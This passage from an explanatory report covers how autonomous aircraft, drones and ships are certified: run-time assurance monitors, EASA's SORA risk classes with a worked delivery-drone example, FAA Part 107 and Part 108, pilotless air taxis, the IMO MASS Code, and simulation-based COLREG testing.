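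Engineers also disagree about how to show that the fallback is safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that verifies the fallback thoroughly in advance and another that checks its plan during operation. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) takes the second approach. The complex controller may take its next step only if the fallback has a plan that would be safe afterwards. Otherwise, the system follows the last plan that passed the check. The fallback can then be a neural network too, and in the paper's simulations such networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding despite occasionally issuing unsafe commands. But the safety proof depends on the accuracy of the aircraft model used to check the plans.

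### Can false alarms stay rare?

The NASA system did much worse on false alarms than on preventing collisions. Hook and colleagues ran it on records of more than 8,000 real Cessna 172 flights near Van Nuys airport in California, covering over 3,000 hours. None ended in a collision, but the system would have intervened needlessly on 34% of them, mostly near the airport, or about one affected flight per hour flown. LeClair and colleagues propose a limit of one nuisance activation per ten hours even for continuous low flying over mountains, and one per 1,000 hours in cruise. Hook and colleagues had to reconstruct details such as bank angle from position reports, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the system clearly needs more tuning.

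Even one false alarm per 1,000 hours is a lot compared with the number of real emergencies. LeClair and colleagues give a rate of 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours for American general aviation, and Hook and colleagues cite an estimate that ground-collision systems could prevent up to 26.2% of them. The systems would then prevent at most one fatal accident every 390,000 hours. A system that met the cruise target throughout the flight would pull up unnecessarily about 390 times for each fatal accident it prevented.

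Most of these interventions would only annoy the pilot, but some could cause a crash. LeClair and colleagues cite the 737 MAX as a reason to count the accidents that a safety system causes as well as those it prevents. They use a risk ratio, the risk of collision with the system divided by the risk without it. If 100 aircraft would have crashed without the system, and it fails to save two of them and causes one new crash, the ratio is 3 ÷ 100, or 0.03.

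On this basis they argue for Level C software on small single-engined aircraft, and for accepting one failure to clear the terrain per 1,000 flight hours. They restrict the argument to systems that rescue an aircraft already in serious danger, so it does not cover an autonomous aircraft that depends on its monitor throughout the flight.

False alarms also matter when there is no pilot. Each one makes the aircraft abandon its task for a manoeuvre that carries some risk, and an aircraft operating near the boundary may switch repeatedly between its task and the manoeuvre. ASTM tells designers to prevent this repeated switching and to set an acceptable false-alarm rate. Some newer designs correct the complex function's commands gradually instead of switching.

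### Use with learned software

Avionics companies took an early interest in using monitors with neural networks. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) treats the network as the complex function in F3269 and suggests using formal proof to check the architecture around it. The network may still behave unexpectedly, but the monitor is meant to stop this from affecting safety.

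The FAA has funded research, including the tests by Hook and colleagues, and EASA has raised the idea of delegated oversight. But neither has yet given applicants an agreed way to certify a learned function in a critical role.

An FAA software specialist contributed an example to F3269 of an autopilot that continues to learn in flight, which neither authority currently allows. If the autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, the monitor switches to a conventional recovery function. If that fails too, the pilot can disconnect the autopilot or take the controls, a second fallback that a pilotless aircraft would not have.

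## How drones and pilotless aircraft are approved by the risk of the operation

The methods described so far try to prevent failures or catch them before they cause an accident. When nobody is on board, regulators can instead accept a less reliable aircraft if its crashes are unlikely to hurt anyone. A drone that crashes once every thousand hours would be unacceptable over a crowd, but if it flew over a closed quarry, its owner would bear nearly all the loss. The evidence an applicant needs therefore depends on the aircraft and on who it could hurt.

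### Europe's three categories

European rules divide drone flights into three categories. The open category covers drones under 25 kg that stay below 120 metres, within the pilot's sight and away from crowds. These flights need no prior authorisation. The certified category covers flights that carry people or cargo dangerous enough to threaten bystanders, and others of comparable risk. Authorities regulate these flights much as they do crewed aircraft, certifying both the aircraft and its operator.

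Most commercial flights beyond the pilot's sight fall into the specific category, which lies between the open and certified categories. Unless the flight matches a scenario that regulators have already assessed, the operator must assess its risk and obtain an authorisation from the national aviation authority. The usual method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), written by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. JARUS published the current version, 2.5, in *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024), and EASA adopted it for Europe in September 2025.

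EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) sets a target of less than one death on the ground per million flight hours. It allows less than one collision with a crewed aircraft per ten million flight hours in airspace where pilots mostly keep clear of each other by eye, and less than one per billion flight hours where controllers keep aircraft apart. EASA chose these values so that drones would endanger uninvolved people no more than crewed aviation does.

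### A delivery flight over a suburb

Suppose a company wants to deliver parcels with a 20 kg drone that is 2.5 metres across and has a top speed of 30 metres per second. It will fly at a height of 100 metres, out of the pilot's sight, over a suburb with up to 5,000 people per square kilometre.

The company first finds the ground risk class, using the drone's size and speed and the most crowded place it could fly over. This is the main part of EASA's table:

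| People per km² | Up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s | Up to 20 m and 120 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uninvolved | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

The delivery drone starts with a ground risk class of 6. The company can then subtract points for safeguards, and each point represents a risk reduction of roughly 90%. It subtracts one point for sheltering, because people spend at most about 10% of their time outdoors and a drone under 25 kg will rarely break through a roof. It can subtract another for a parachute if the designer has evidence that the parachute makes a crash about ten times less dangerous, and if no single failure can both cause the crash and make the parachute less effective. With both points subtracted,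 the final ground risk class is 4.

The next step is to assign the air risk class, which runs from a, where crewed aircraft hardly ever fly, to d, where they are common. Low-level uncontrolled airspace over a populated area normally starts in class c. The company might lower this to b by flying only where and when it can show that crewed aircraft are rare.

Even in class b, the drone needs some way to avoid the remaining traffic. EASA accepts fairly basic technology for this and expects a drone flying below 500 feet to avoid other aircraft mostly by descending quickly. In class d, regular operators would need equipment that meets recognised detect-and-avoid standards, such as ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft.

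The ground and air risk classes together determine the specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), from I to VI. The SAIL represents how much confidence is required that the operation will stay under control. The table shows how the safeguards change the result for this drone.

| Safeguards | Ground risk class | SAIL in air class b | SAIL in air class c |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | V | V |
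| Sheltering | 5 | IV | IV |
| Sheltering and parachute | 4 | III | IV |
| Sheltering and a parachute shown to cut the risk by 99% | 3 | II | IV |

With sheltering, the ordinary parachute and quiet airspace, the flight is SAIL III.

The company must also consider what happens if the drone leaves its planned area. EASA sets the extent of the surrounding area to be assessed as the distance the drone could cover in three minutes at top speed, here 5.4 km. The lowest of three containment standards is enough if that surrounding area averages fewer than 50,000 people per square kilometre and there is no outdoor crowd of more than 40,000 within one kilometre of the planned area. Under that standard, the drone may leave its planned area no more than about once per 1,000 flight hours, and a person or an automatic system must end the flight immediately when it does.

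### What each level demands of the software

SAIL determines how rigorously the company must meet 17 operational safety objectives. EASA grades each objective on how well a measure reduces risk and how strong the evidence for it is, and the lower of the two is the overall grade. At SAIL III, the objective for operating procedures requires a high grade, nine others require a medium grade, six require a low grade, and one does not apply. Most of the objectives that require a low grade concern the drone's design, including system safety, recovery from human error and the data link. At SAIL V, 15 of the 17 require a high grade.

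The difference between SAIL levels is particularly large for software. At SAIL III, the designer assesses what could go wrong and explains why the design keeps hazards small, and a simple written justification with diagrams can be enough. The system-safety objective explicitly requires a recognised development standard, or an equivalent method, only at SAIL V and VI, for software whose errors could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic failure. A delivery drone operating at SAIL V would need to meet this requirement, but the same drone running the same program would not if a parachute and sheltering brought the operation down to SAIL III.

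The next table shows who must vouch for the design at each level, the rate of losing control that the level roughly corresponds to, and the amount of failure-free flying needed to support that rate with 95% confidence.

| SAIL | Losses of control per flight hour | Failure-free hours | Evidence for the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 10⁻¹ | 30 | Designer's statement |
| II | 10⁻² | 300 | Designer's statement |
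| III | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | Designer's statement |
| IV | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | EASA design verification report |
| V | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | EASA type certificate |
| VI | 10⁻⁶ | 3,000,000 | EASA type certificate |

EASA publishes the test-flight hours for the first three SAIL levels, and the hours for the other levels can be calculated with the zero-failure formula used earlier for DO-178C. EASA accepts test flying as partial evidence at the lower levels but generally considers it infeasible from SAIL IV upwards.

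EASA's figures also allow a rough check on whether the delivery flight meets the target. A crash by a drone of this size endangers about 65 square metres, which in the densest part of the suburb contains 0.325 people on average. Sheltering and the parachute each remove 90% of the risk, so the expected number of deaths is

0.325 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 10⁻³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour.

That is three times the target. The flight would just meet the target over a suburb with 1,500 people per square kilometre. The real average is probably lower than this calculation suggests, because SORA scores a whole flight by its most crowded stretch. Still, the levels are broad bands, and EASA says SAIL is not a quantitative measure.

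Neither risk class depends on how much the software decides. A drone that follows fixed waypoints and one that uses a neural network to pick its own landing spot get the same classes if they have the same size, speed and route. For SAIL II, however, EASA does ask the designer for a brief justification of novel or complex features.

### Waivers and type certificates in the United States

The American rules for small drones, Part 107, date from 2016 and require the pilot or an observer to keep the drone in sight. A company that wants to fly beyond that range can ask the FAA for a waiver. The agency judges each request on the details of the proposed flights, which suits experiments but is slow and gives the next applicant little certainty. According to the FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026), the agency has started using AI to process Part 107 waivers more quickly. It has also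 certified seven drone operators under Part 135, the rules for charter and other small commercial carriers.

The FAA can also issue a type certificate for the drone itself. For lower-risk designs it developed durability and reliability testing, in which the applicant flies the drone for a set number of hours under the conditions in which it will operate. No failure during those hours may cause the drone to crash, go out of control, leave its permitted area or make an emergency landing outside a planned recovery site. The FAA requires more hours for drones that will fly over more people. Matternet's M2, a small delivery drone with four rotors, received the first type certificate under this method in September 2022.

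The software requirements for the M2 are short. Matternet had to control and record every software change, keep a system for reporting defects, and test all software that could affect safety. It did not have to follow DO-178C. The flight test counts crashes from every cause, so nobody has to estimate separately how likely the software is to fail.

The same formula as in Europe gives the failure rate that the hours support, and a company can use it to test modest reliability claims. A thousand failure-free hours give 95% confidence that the drone fails no more than about once in 330 hours, and 3,000 support a rate of once in 1,000 hours. If the drone fails once during testing, the second claim requires about 4,700 hours.

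The result holds only if later flights resemble the test. A software fault that appears once every 20,000 hours has about a 14% chance of showing up in 3,000 hours of testing. If 1,000 drones then each fly 3,000 hours a year, the fault will appear about 150 times a year. To allow for wear, EASA limits the life of parts in its own test-based method based on the hours flown by the drone that flew longest in the test. A company therefore can't show how parts hold up over 3,000 hours by flying 100 new drones for 30 hours each.

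### The proposed Part 108

In August 2025, the FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, for routine flights beyond the pilot's line of sight. It would cover drones of up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg) flying below 400 feet. The manufacturer would declare that the drone meets FAA-accepted industry standards instead of seeking a type certificate. Operators would need a permit or, for riskier flights, a certificate, depending on factors such as fleet size and the number of people below.

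Under the rule, the drone would largely fly itself, and a flight coordinator would monitor it and intervene through simplified commands rather than steer it by hand. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the whole operation. Separate companies, regulated under a companion rule called Part 146, could provide services such as keeping drones' planned routes apart.

Under the most disputed provision, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position electronically would have to yield to a Part 108 drone in some circumstances (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The exceptions include aircraft arriving at or leaving airports, and flights over the most densely populated areas.

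This rule would spare drone makers much of the difficulty of specifying "see and avoid", because software can easily receive a broadcast position. But it would shift some of the burden to pilots, who may have little chance of spotting a small drone in time to avoid it. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association wants the FAA to keep right-of-way rules based on manoeuvrability and to require drones to detect all aircraft, whether or not they broadcast their position. The FAA reopened public comments on the issue in January 2026, and the US Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

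Part 108 is not yet in force. The final version went to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July 2026 and was still there on 8 December, a day after Congress's deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The drone industry association AUVSI urged the government to publish the rule because companies had made plans around the deadline. Until the FAA issues it, companies still depend on waivers, exemptions and individual certificates.

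### Can operating limits replace software assurance?

The best argument for operating limits is that they bring the required reliability within reach of testing. Relaxing the allowed failure rate from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³ makes the test a million times shorter. This works for any software, including a neural network that no reviewer can interpret, because an authority can check a population map or a parachute test without reading code.

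Limits also let a company build its evidence in stages. In EASA's example, an operator is approved at SAIL II to fly over areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre. After 3,000 hours without losing control, the operator could be allowed to fly over areas with ten times that density at SAIL III, provided nothing else changes and the busier areas introduce no new hazards. Littlewood and Strigini's objection to trusting a good record has less force here because the record is long enough to support this modest claim.

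However, each limit rests on an assumption that could be wrong. The risk estimate for the delivery flight is cut to a tenth because people are sheltered indoors, and to a tenth again because the drone has a parachute. Boeing's analysis of MCAS similarly relied on certain flight conditions being unlikely. If a street festival brings everyone outdoors, the drone can be ten times as dangerous as calculated, even with no fault in its software.

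Some of the limits also depend on software. A geofence works only if the drone can determine its position and something stops it at the boundary. The applicant has to show that this works, as with any run-time monitor. When an operation needs the highest containment standard, EASA itself must verify the design, even if the SAIL is low.

Because the targets apply per flight hour, total risk grows with the size of the fleet. A thousand drones each flying 3,000 hours a year would fly three million hours in total. At the limit of one death per million hours, they would kill about three people a year, and at SAIL III they could lose control 3,000 times. They would also share the same software, so one bad update could bring down many of them on the same day. Authorities may eventually need to limit a fleet's total risk as well as the risk of each flight.

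Limits are therefore a good substitute for software assurance when the drone is small, the main danger is a crash and few people are exposed. They are a less convincing substitute as the aircraft gets larger or the area busier, and SORA accordingly brings back development standards at SAIL V. Commenters told EASA that the step up from SAIL IV was steep, particularly for development assurance, but EASA kept it, citing the higher risk.

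### Aircraft with passengers or heavy cargo

SORA excludes flights that carry people because a route over few people reduces the risk to those on the ground but does little to protect passengers. Removing the pilot from a cargo aircraft does not necessarily keep it out of the certified category, which covers any operation that remains above ground risk class 7 after mitigation. Under SORA's table, a Cessna Caravan, a single-engined aircraft with a wingspan of about 16 metres, would start in class 8 over the suburb in the delivery example.

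China was the first country to certify a pilotless passenger aircraft, the two-seat EHang EH216-S. Existing Chinese rules did not fit the design, so the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) issued special conditions for it in February 2022. These covered the data link and ground control station as well as the aircraft's structure, propulsion and systems. The CAAC issued the type certificate in October 2023 and a production certificate in April 2024. In March 2025 it certified two operators, in Guangzhou and Hefei, to carry paying passengers, initially on services such as sightseeing.

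EHang says it made more than 40,000 test flights for the certification programme. If those flights averaged ten minutes and none involved a dangerous failure, they would support a claim of no more than about one dangerous failure per 2,200 hours. That rate would be far too high for an airliner, so the case for safety has to rest mainly on backup systems, analysis and limits on where the aircraft flies.

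The EH216-S has no flight controls for its passengers. Its software flies a route chosen in advance, keeps the aircraft stable and responds to faults, while staff in a ground control centre monitor the flight and can order it to change course or land. The aircraft can fly without a pilot mainly because its operators have removed most of the decisions from the flight, so its software has fewer choices to make than Garmin Autoland, which picks its own airport.

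Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary, is seeking an FAA type certificate for a four-passenger electric air taxi that would carry passengers without a pilot from the start. Software would fly the aircraft and handle foreseeable emergencies. A supervisor on the ground, possibly responsible for several aircraft, could choose among approved actions. Wisk plans for the software to make decisions using predictable, hand-written rules rather than a neural network. Its production-style aircraft, Generation 6, first flew in December 2025, so most of its flight testing remained at the start of 2026.

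Reliable Robotics is adding automation to the Cessna Caravan. Its system controls the aircraft from taxiing through take-off and landing, while a remote pilot supervises and talks to air traffic control. In November 2023 the company flew a Caravan in California with nobody on board and a remote pilot supervising from about 50 miles away. The FAA had accepted its certification plan that June. The plan uses existing rules, without special conditions or exemptions. It can do so partly because the Caravan already has a type certificate and the automation follows conventional, testable procedures.

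Merlin also fits its system to existing aircraft, but plans to keep a pilot on board at first. It wants to reduce the crew step by step as it gains experience. The software is meant to fly from take-off to touchdown and interpret controllers' spoken instructions while the pilot supervises. The pilot is a particularly important safeguard because understanding speech is harder to specify than holding a course. New Zealand's aviation authority is leading the civil certification, and the FAA would then validate the result.

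At the end of 2025, none of the three American companies had FAA approval for commercial flights without a pilot on board. The route to approval was still developing in June 2026, when the FAA and EASA agreed to align their approval of advanced aircraft and speed up the introduction of automated flight decks (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*). Wisk and Reliable Robotics have avoided some of the hardest questions by using conventional software for critical decisions. If a neural network made those decisions with nobody on board in control, the aircraft would fall under EASA's AI Level 3, which has no agreed route to certification.

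## How autonomous ships are approved as equivalent to crewed ones

Flag states ask for equivalence, which means the owner of an autonomous ship has to show that it is as safe as a conventional one even though software or shore staff do some or all of the crew's work. Drone operators can often win approval by keeping the drone away from people. Shipowners are less able to do this because cargo ships share ports, straits and fishing grounds with crewed vessels, and they must also comply with international rules that assume there are people on board.

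SOLAS has long allowed equivalence arguments for individual pieces of equipment. A flag state may accept a substitute for something the convention prescribes if trials or other evidence satisfy it that the substitute is at least as effective. For example, SOLAS has a rule on the view from the bridge, and the designer of a ship without a bridge can show fairly easily that cameras cover the same stretch of sea. The rule also depends implicitly on a trained officer who is watching that sea and will recognise a kayak, and the officer is harder to replace. Much of SOLAS similarly prescribes equipment on the assumption that a competent person will use it.

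Until 2026, owners of autonomous ships depended on experimental approvals and individual arrangements with flag states, as gCaptain notes.

### The MASS Code

The IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the first international framework for autonomous ships, the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, in May 2026. It took effect on 1 July 2026 as a voluntary code for cargo ships. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026), the code covers ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, though the committee invited governments to apply it to smaller ones as far as practicable. It excludes warships, other government ships on non-commercial service, and high-speed cargo craft.

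The Code supplements SOLAS and applies to individual functions. A ship with a crew on board still comes under it if, for example, only the navigation is autonomous or remote (DNV, *IMO MSC 111*, 2026).

Part of the Code sets principles for every MASS on matters such as risk assessment, software and staffing. The rest is goal-based. Each chapter sets a goal, functional requirements that serve it, and usually "expected performances" that show what meeting a requirement involves. For navigation, the goal is safe navigation. One functional requirement is that someone must be able to override the navigation system from any place that can control it. The expected performance is that the override is simple to use, works independently of the system it overrides and takes effect immediately.

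Several requirements cover work that a crew does besides steering. A fire in one compartment must not cause a loss of control unless that compartment is directly linked to the ship's control. Systems must detect a fire and confirm it by independent means, since nobody is aboard to check. A ship without a crew must also be able to help people in distress. Survivors need rescue equipment that works without a crew, somewhere safe to stay, and a way to talk to the staff on shore.

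Under the current road map, described in IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026), governments will develop a mandatory version of the Code in 2028 and expect to adopt it by 1 July 2030. It would enter into force on 1 January 2032. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) gave a date as early as 2028 for the Code to become binding. That date may come from an older road map, described in *Slow Steaming to a Mandatory International MASS Code* (Cain and Orford, 2022), which would have brought a mandatory code into force on 1 January 2028.

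IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) records that several delegations called the timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036. The committee kept the 2030 target for adoption but accepted that it might have to revisit that date.

### Risk assessment and software

The applicant must assess the risks of every autonomous or remote function and show that the ship is as safe as a conventional one. The assessment has to cover single failures and events that affect several systems at once, such as a power cut that disables both the radar and the radio. The Code calls for independent layers of protection, with more layers where the risk is greater.

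It leaves the choice of method to the applicant and the flag state. One of the methods it lists, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from control actions that would be unsafe and works back to their causes. This suits autonomous ships because it can reveal dangers that arise even when every part is working. For example, the software might correctly turn the ship to starboard, but two minutes too late, because it waited for the camera to confirm what the radar had already detected.

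The software requirements are much less specific than in aviation. The Code allows flag states to use recognised software standards to check compliance with its principles, but it sets no counterpart to DAL A or SIL 4. It also calls for software that is explainable "for all decision-making processes". Taken literally, this would exclude most image-recognition networks, as would the European Cockpit Association's objection to "black box" systems. Flag states will probably interpret it less strictly, but they have no common guidance on how much leeway to allow.

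### Operating modes and fallback states

An applicant must describe who or what performs each function in each phase of the voyage. For example, a container ship might leave port under remote control, cross open water with software navigating and a person supervising from shore, and take a crew on board for the arrival. Each of these is a mode of operation, and the applicant must define when the ship may switch between them.

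The Code distinguishes the operational design domain (ODD) of a single system from the operational envelope of the whole ship. Suppose the container ship's cameras need two nautical miles of visibility, and fog reduces visibility to half a mile, putting the cameras outside their ODD. If the approved envelope allows the ship to continue at reduced speed using radar, the ship is only in what the Code calls a degraded state. If the radar then fails too, the ship has left its envelope and must enter a fallback state, such as stopping or anchoring. If the fallback fails, the operator activates a contingency plan, perhaps by sending a tug.

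Finding a safe fallback is easier for a ship than for an aircraft but harder than for a train. A ship can stop its engine, but wind and current will still move it. If it drifts at two knots towards a shore six nautical miles away, help has three hours to arrive. In a narrow channel, a stopped ship may endanger others within minutes. The Code therefore allows for several fallback states, and requires more than one independent fallback to be available at all times if the risk assessment shows a need for it.

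### The master ashore

Every MASS must have a human master, who is responsible for its safe operation in every mode. The master must be on board if anyone else is, but may otherwise work from a remote operations centre on shore. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at a time, and each needs enough time to understand the situation before taking command.

Remote operators must meet at least the qualification requirements of the international convention on seafarers' training. The remote control centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates, and it must never be possible to control a ship from two places at once. If a centre is approved for one operator to control one ship, adding a second ship may mean re-examining the assumptions behind that approval.

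Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, sees a contradiction in an advanced draft of the Code, which defines autonomous systems as ones that act without human intervention yet requires human oversight and control. The adopted text keeps both the definition and the requirement. They are compatible in principle, because software can make a decision without help while a person remains able to overrule it. In practice, the Code rules out a ship that nobody is ready to take over. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026), a vice president of the American classification society ABS, describes a similar shift in the industry from fully unmanned ships to supervised and remotely supported ones.

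The Code requires the ship's connection to shore to survive any single failure. If the connection is lost anyway, the master remains responsible but can no longer intervene, and the ship must enter a fallback state when necessary. The software then has to keep the ship safe by itself, so the applicant cannot use the master's supervision as evidence that it will.

Even with a perfect link, supervision is useful only if there is time to act. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) describes a South Korean concept study for a 325,000-tonne-class ore carrier whose crew would leave the bridge empty in specific low-risk conditions, such as open-ocean passage. If the ship travels at 14 knots and an officer needs ten minutes to reach the bridge and understand what is happening, it will cover about 2.3 nautical miles before the officer can act.

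| What the sensors detect | Distance when detected | Closing speed | Distance left after ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship approaching head-on at 14 knots | 12 nautical miles | 28 knots | 7.3 nautical miles |
| Small fishing boat, stopped | 3 nautical miles | 14 knots | 0.7 nautical miles |

The officer has plenty of time to deal with the approaching ship, but the fishing boat would be only about 1.2 km away, which is very close for a ship more than 300 metres long. For encounters with small boats, the safety case must therefore rest mainly on the software.

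### From concept to certificate

The Code sets out an approval process in five steps, which may overlap. For the ore carrier, they would work roughly as follows:

1. **Preliminary design development.** The applicant writes a concept of operations, which states where and when the bridge may be empty, what the software does and who must be ready to return. It comes with a first risk assessment and a proposed approval basis, the set of requirements against which the flag state will judge the ship.
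2. **Preliminary design approval.** The applicant completes the risk assessment, lists which tasks belong to people and which to software, and identifies every rule from which the ship departs. One would be the requirement for an officer on watch on the bridge. The applicant must justify each substitute and submit a plan for testing it.
3. **Testing.** Engineers test individual systems, usually run simulations, and then test the full-size ship. The flag state can issue a provisional certificate that lets the ship operate during these tests, in a limited area and for a limited time.
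4. **Final approval.** The applicant links each requirement to the evidence that the ship meets it. After a survey, the flag state or a classification society acting for it issues a MASS Safety Certificate, with a record of the ship's operating limits, fallback states and approved remote centres.
5. **Operation.** Surveyors inspect the ship every year and again after major changes, which can include software updates.

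According to the IMO, simulation should not replace full-scale testing. This is a sensible precaution, because a simulator can only test a ship against the waves, radar echoes and other ships that its programmers included. But a full-size ship can meet only a tiny fraction of the encounters that a simulator can produce, so most evidence on rare situations will still come from simulation.

Classification societies also helped to write the Code through their association, IACS, which contributed definitions and technical input, according to IACS (2026). DNV's guideline for autonomous and remotely operated ships sets out a similar process, from a concept of operations through risk analysis to testing. Its class rules for these ships, called AROS, separate four groups of functions: navigation, engineering, operations and safety. For each group, the approval specifies remote control, decision support,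 supervised autonomy or full autonomy. A ship could therefore have supervised autonomy for navigation while engineers on board look after the machinery as usual.

In November 2026 the Singaporean company ST Engineering announced that DNV had given its AUTONOMAST autonomy kit an approval in principle under these rules. *ST Engineering’s AUTONOMAST Secures DNV Approval in Principle* (Ozberk, 2026) reports that the company calls this a world first. An approval in principle means the society has reviewed a concept and found no obvious reason why a finished design could not comply. It corresponds to the early steps of the Code's process. A shipowner who installs the kit still needs approval for the specific ship, its route and its shore centre, and must have a flag state willing to certify the result.

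The later steps can be gradual. The Norwegian container ship *Yara Birkeland*, an 80-metre electric vessel, started carrying fertiliser commercially on a short coastal route in 2022. It sailed with a crew on board so that engineers could test the autonomous systems while people could still take over. The Code now recommends the same approach, with extra layers of protection during testing that the final design may not have. Japan's MEGURI2040 project has also relied on extensive trials, with four ships and two remote centres in its second stage, according to IMO.

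If the owner moves a ship to another flag, the ship's certificate lapses, and the new flag state must satisfy itself that the ship complies. Before the committee adopted the Code, some delegates were unsure whether the flag state or the coastal state should issue provisional certificates. The final text gives the task to the "Administration", SOLAS's term for the flag state. One delegation nevertheless reiterated its country's right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into its waters.

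Classification societies are also extending their rules to vessels outside the Code. In December 2026, ABS published dedicated requirements for commercial and government unmanned surface vessels (Schuler, 2026, *ABS Rolls Out Classification Requirements for Unmanned Surface Vessels*).

### Turning the collision regulations into tests

Autonomous ships must obey the 1972 International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREG). These are the maritime counterpart of aviation's "see and avoid" rule, but more detailed. When two power-driven ships meet in sight of each other, the regulations usually determine which must keep clear and which must hold its course. This detail makes them easier to program than "see and avoid", although many of the conditions still depend on a sailor's judgement.

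| Rule | Main requirement | How far a test can decide compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 13, overtaking | A ship coming up from more than 22.5° behind another's beam keeps clear | The angle is exact |
| 14, head-on | Ships on "reciprocal or nearly reciprocal courses" both turn to starboard | Someone must choose a number for "nearly" |
| 15, crossing | A ship with another on its starboard side keeps clear and avoids crossing ahead "if the circumstances of the case admit" | Mostly, apart from the exception |
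| 17, stand-on ship | The other ship holds its course and speed, but must act if the ship that should keep clear can no longer prevent a collision alone | Holding course is measurable; the moment to abandon it is harder to define |
| 8, avoiding action | Act in "ample time", with a change large enough for others to notice | Someone must choose the time and the size |
| 6, safe speed | Choose a speed suited to visibility, traffic and other conditions | Only for conditions defined in advance |
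| 2, responsibility | Take any precaution required by "the ordinary practice of seamen" | No general test exists |

The Code requires "timely" decisions in accordance with COLREG but gives no figures, so the applicant and the flag state have to settle what counts as timely.

Good seamanship, which Rule 8 also mentions, is hard to define with numbers. An experienced officer may slow down near a group of small boats because one of them could turn without warning, or expect a ferry to change course at a buoy because it always does. Engineers can write a requirement for any one of these habits but, as with see and avoid, they cannot tell when the list is complete.

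Rule 2 also requires a ship to depart from the other rules when necessary to avoid immediate danger. A test that counts every departure as a failure could therefore penalise the right decision. Encounters between three ships cause a similar problem, because the rules may require the autonomous ship to turn for one approaching ship and hold its course for another. The steering rules mostly describe pairs of ships and leave such conflicts to good seamanship.

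### A crossing encounter in numbers

Engineers can express the measurable parts of COLREG in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time. Suppose the applicant and the flag state agree that the ship must always stay at least half a nautical mile from others. With G meaning "at every moment" and d(t) the distance at time t, the requirement is

G (d(t) ≥ 0.5).

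A computer can check this against a simulated voyage and also calculate by how much the ship passed or failed. This margin is called the robustness score:

ρ = the smallest value of d(t) − 0.5 during the voyage.

A positive score is a pass and a negative score is a failure. If several requirements must hold at once, the overall score is the lowest of their individual scores. A requirement based on Rule 15 could be that whenever the ship has to give way in a crossing, it must turn at least 30° to starboard within one minute.

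For example, an autonomous ship is heading north at 12 knots. Another ship, four nautical miles east and four north of it, is heading west at the same speed. If neither turns, they will collide in 20 minutes. The other ship is on the starboard side, so the autonomous ship must give way. The results below assume that the autonomous ship turns instantly and then keeps its new course.

| Turn to starboard | Time before collision | Closest distance (nautical miles) | Score |
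|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 20 minutes | 0.49 | −0.01 |
| 30° | 20 minutes | 1.46 | 0.96 |
| 30° | 5 minutes | 0.37 | −0.13 |
| 60° | 5 minutes | 0.71 | 0.21 |

The 60° turn at five minutes passes the distance test, but most officers would call it far too late, so the tester needs a separate requirement for "ample time". The turn would fail with a limit of eight minutes and pass with a limit of four, so much of the result depends on a number that COLREG does not contain.

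### Searching for the encounters that fail

Once a computer can score each encounter, testers have to decide which encounters to simulate. If they vary five quantities, such as the other ship's speed, course and starting position, and try 20 values of each, they get 3.2 million combinations. At ten seconds per simulation, one computer would need about a year. Three other ships with four quantities each would give about four thousand trillion combinations.

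Torben, Glomsrud and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic*, proposed a way to choose the tests automatically. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that uses the results so far to predict the score of an untested encounter and to estimate how uncertain that prediction is. The method works as follows:

1. Testers write the requirements in signal temporal logic and set the range of encounters to cover.
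2. The program simulates some encounters and calculates their scores.
3. The Gaussian process predicts the scores of the remaining encounters.
4. The program next simulates an encounter with a low predicted score or high uncertainty, then updates the model.
5. It stops when it finds a failure, or when the model predicts passes across the whole range with the required confidence.

The model might predict a score of 0.8 ± 0.1 for one encounter and 0.9 ± 1.0 for another. The second is more useful to simulate next because its score could be as low as −0.1, even though its predicted score is higher.

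The researchers tried the method on a collision-avoidance system for a small high-speed vessel, which had to keep a safe distance, complete its mission and follow COLREG. The method verified some of these requirements in a practical amount of computing time and found failures that would have been hard to find by hand or by trying every combination.

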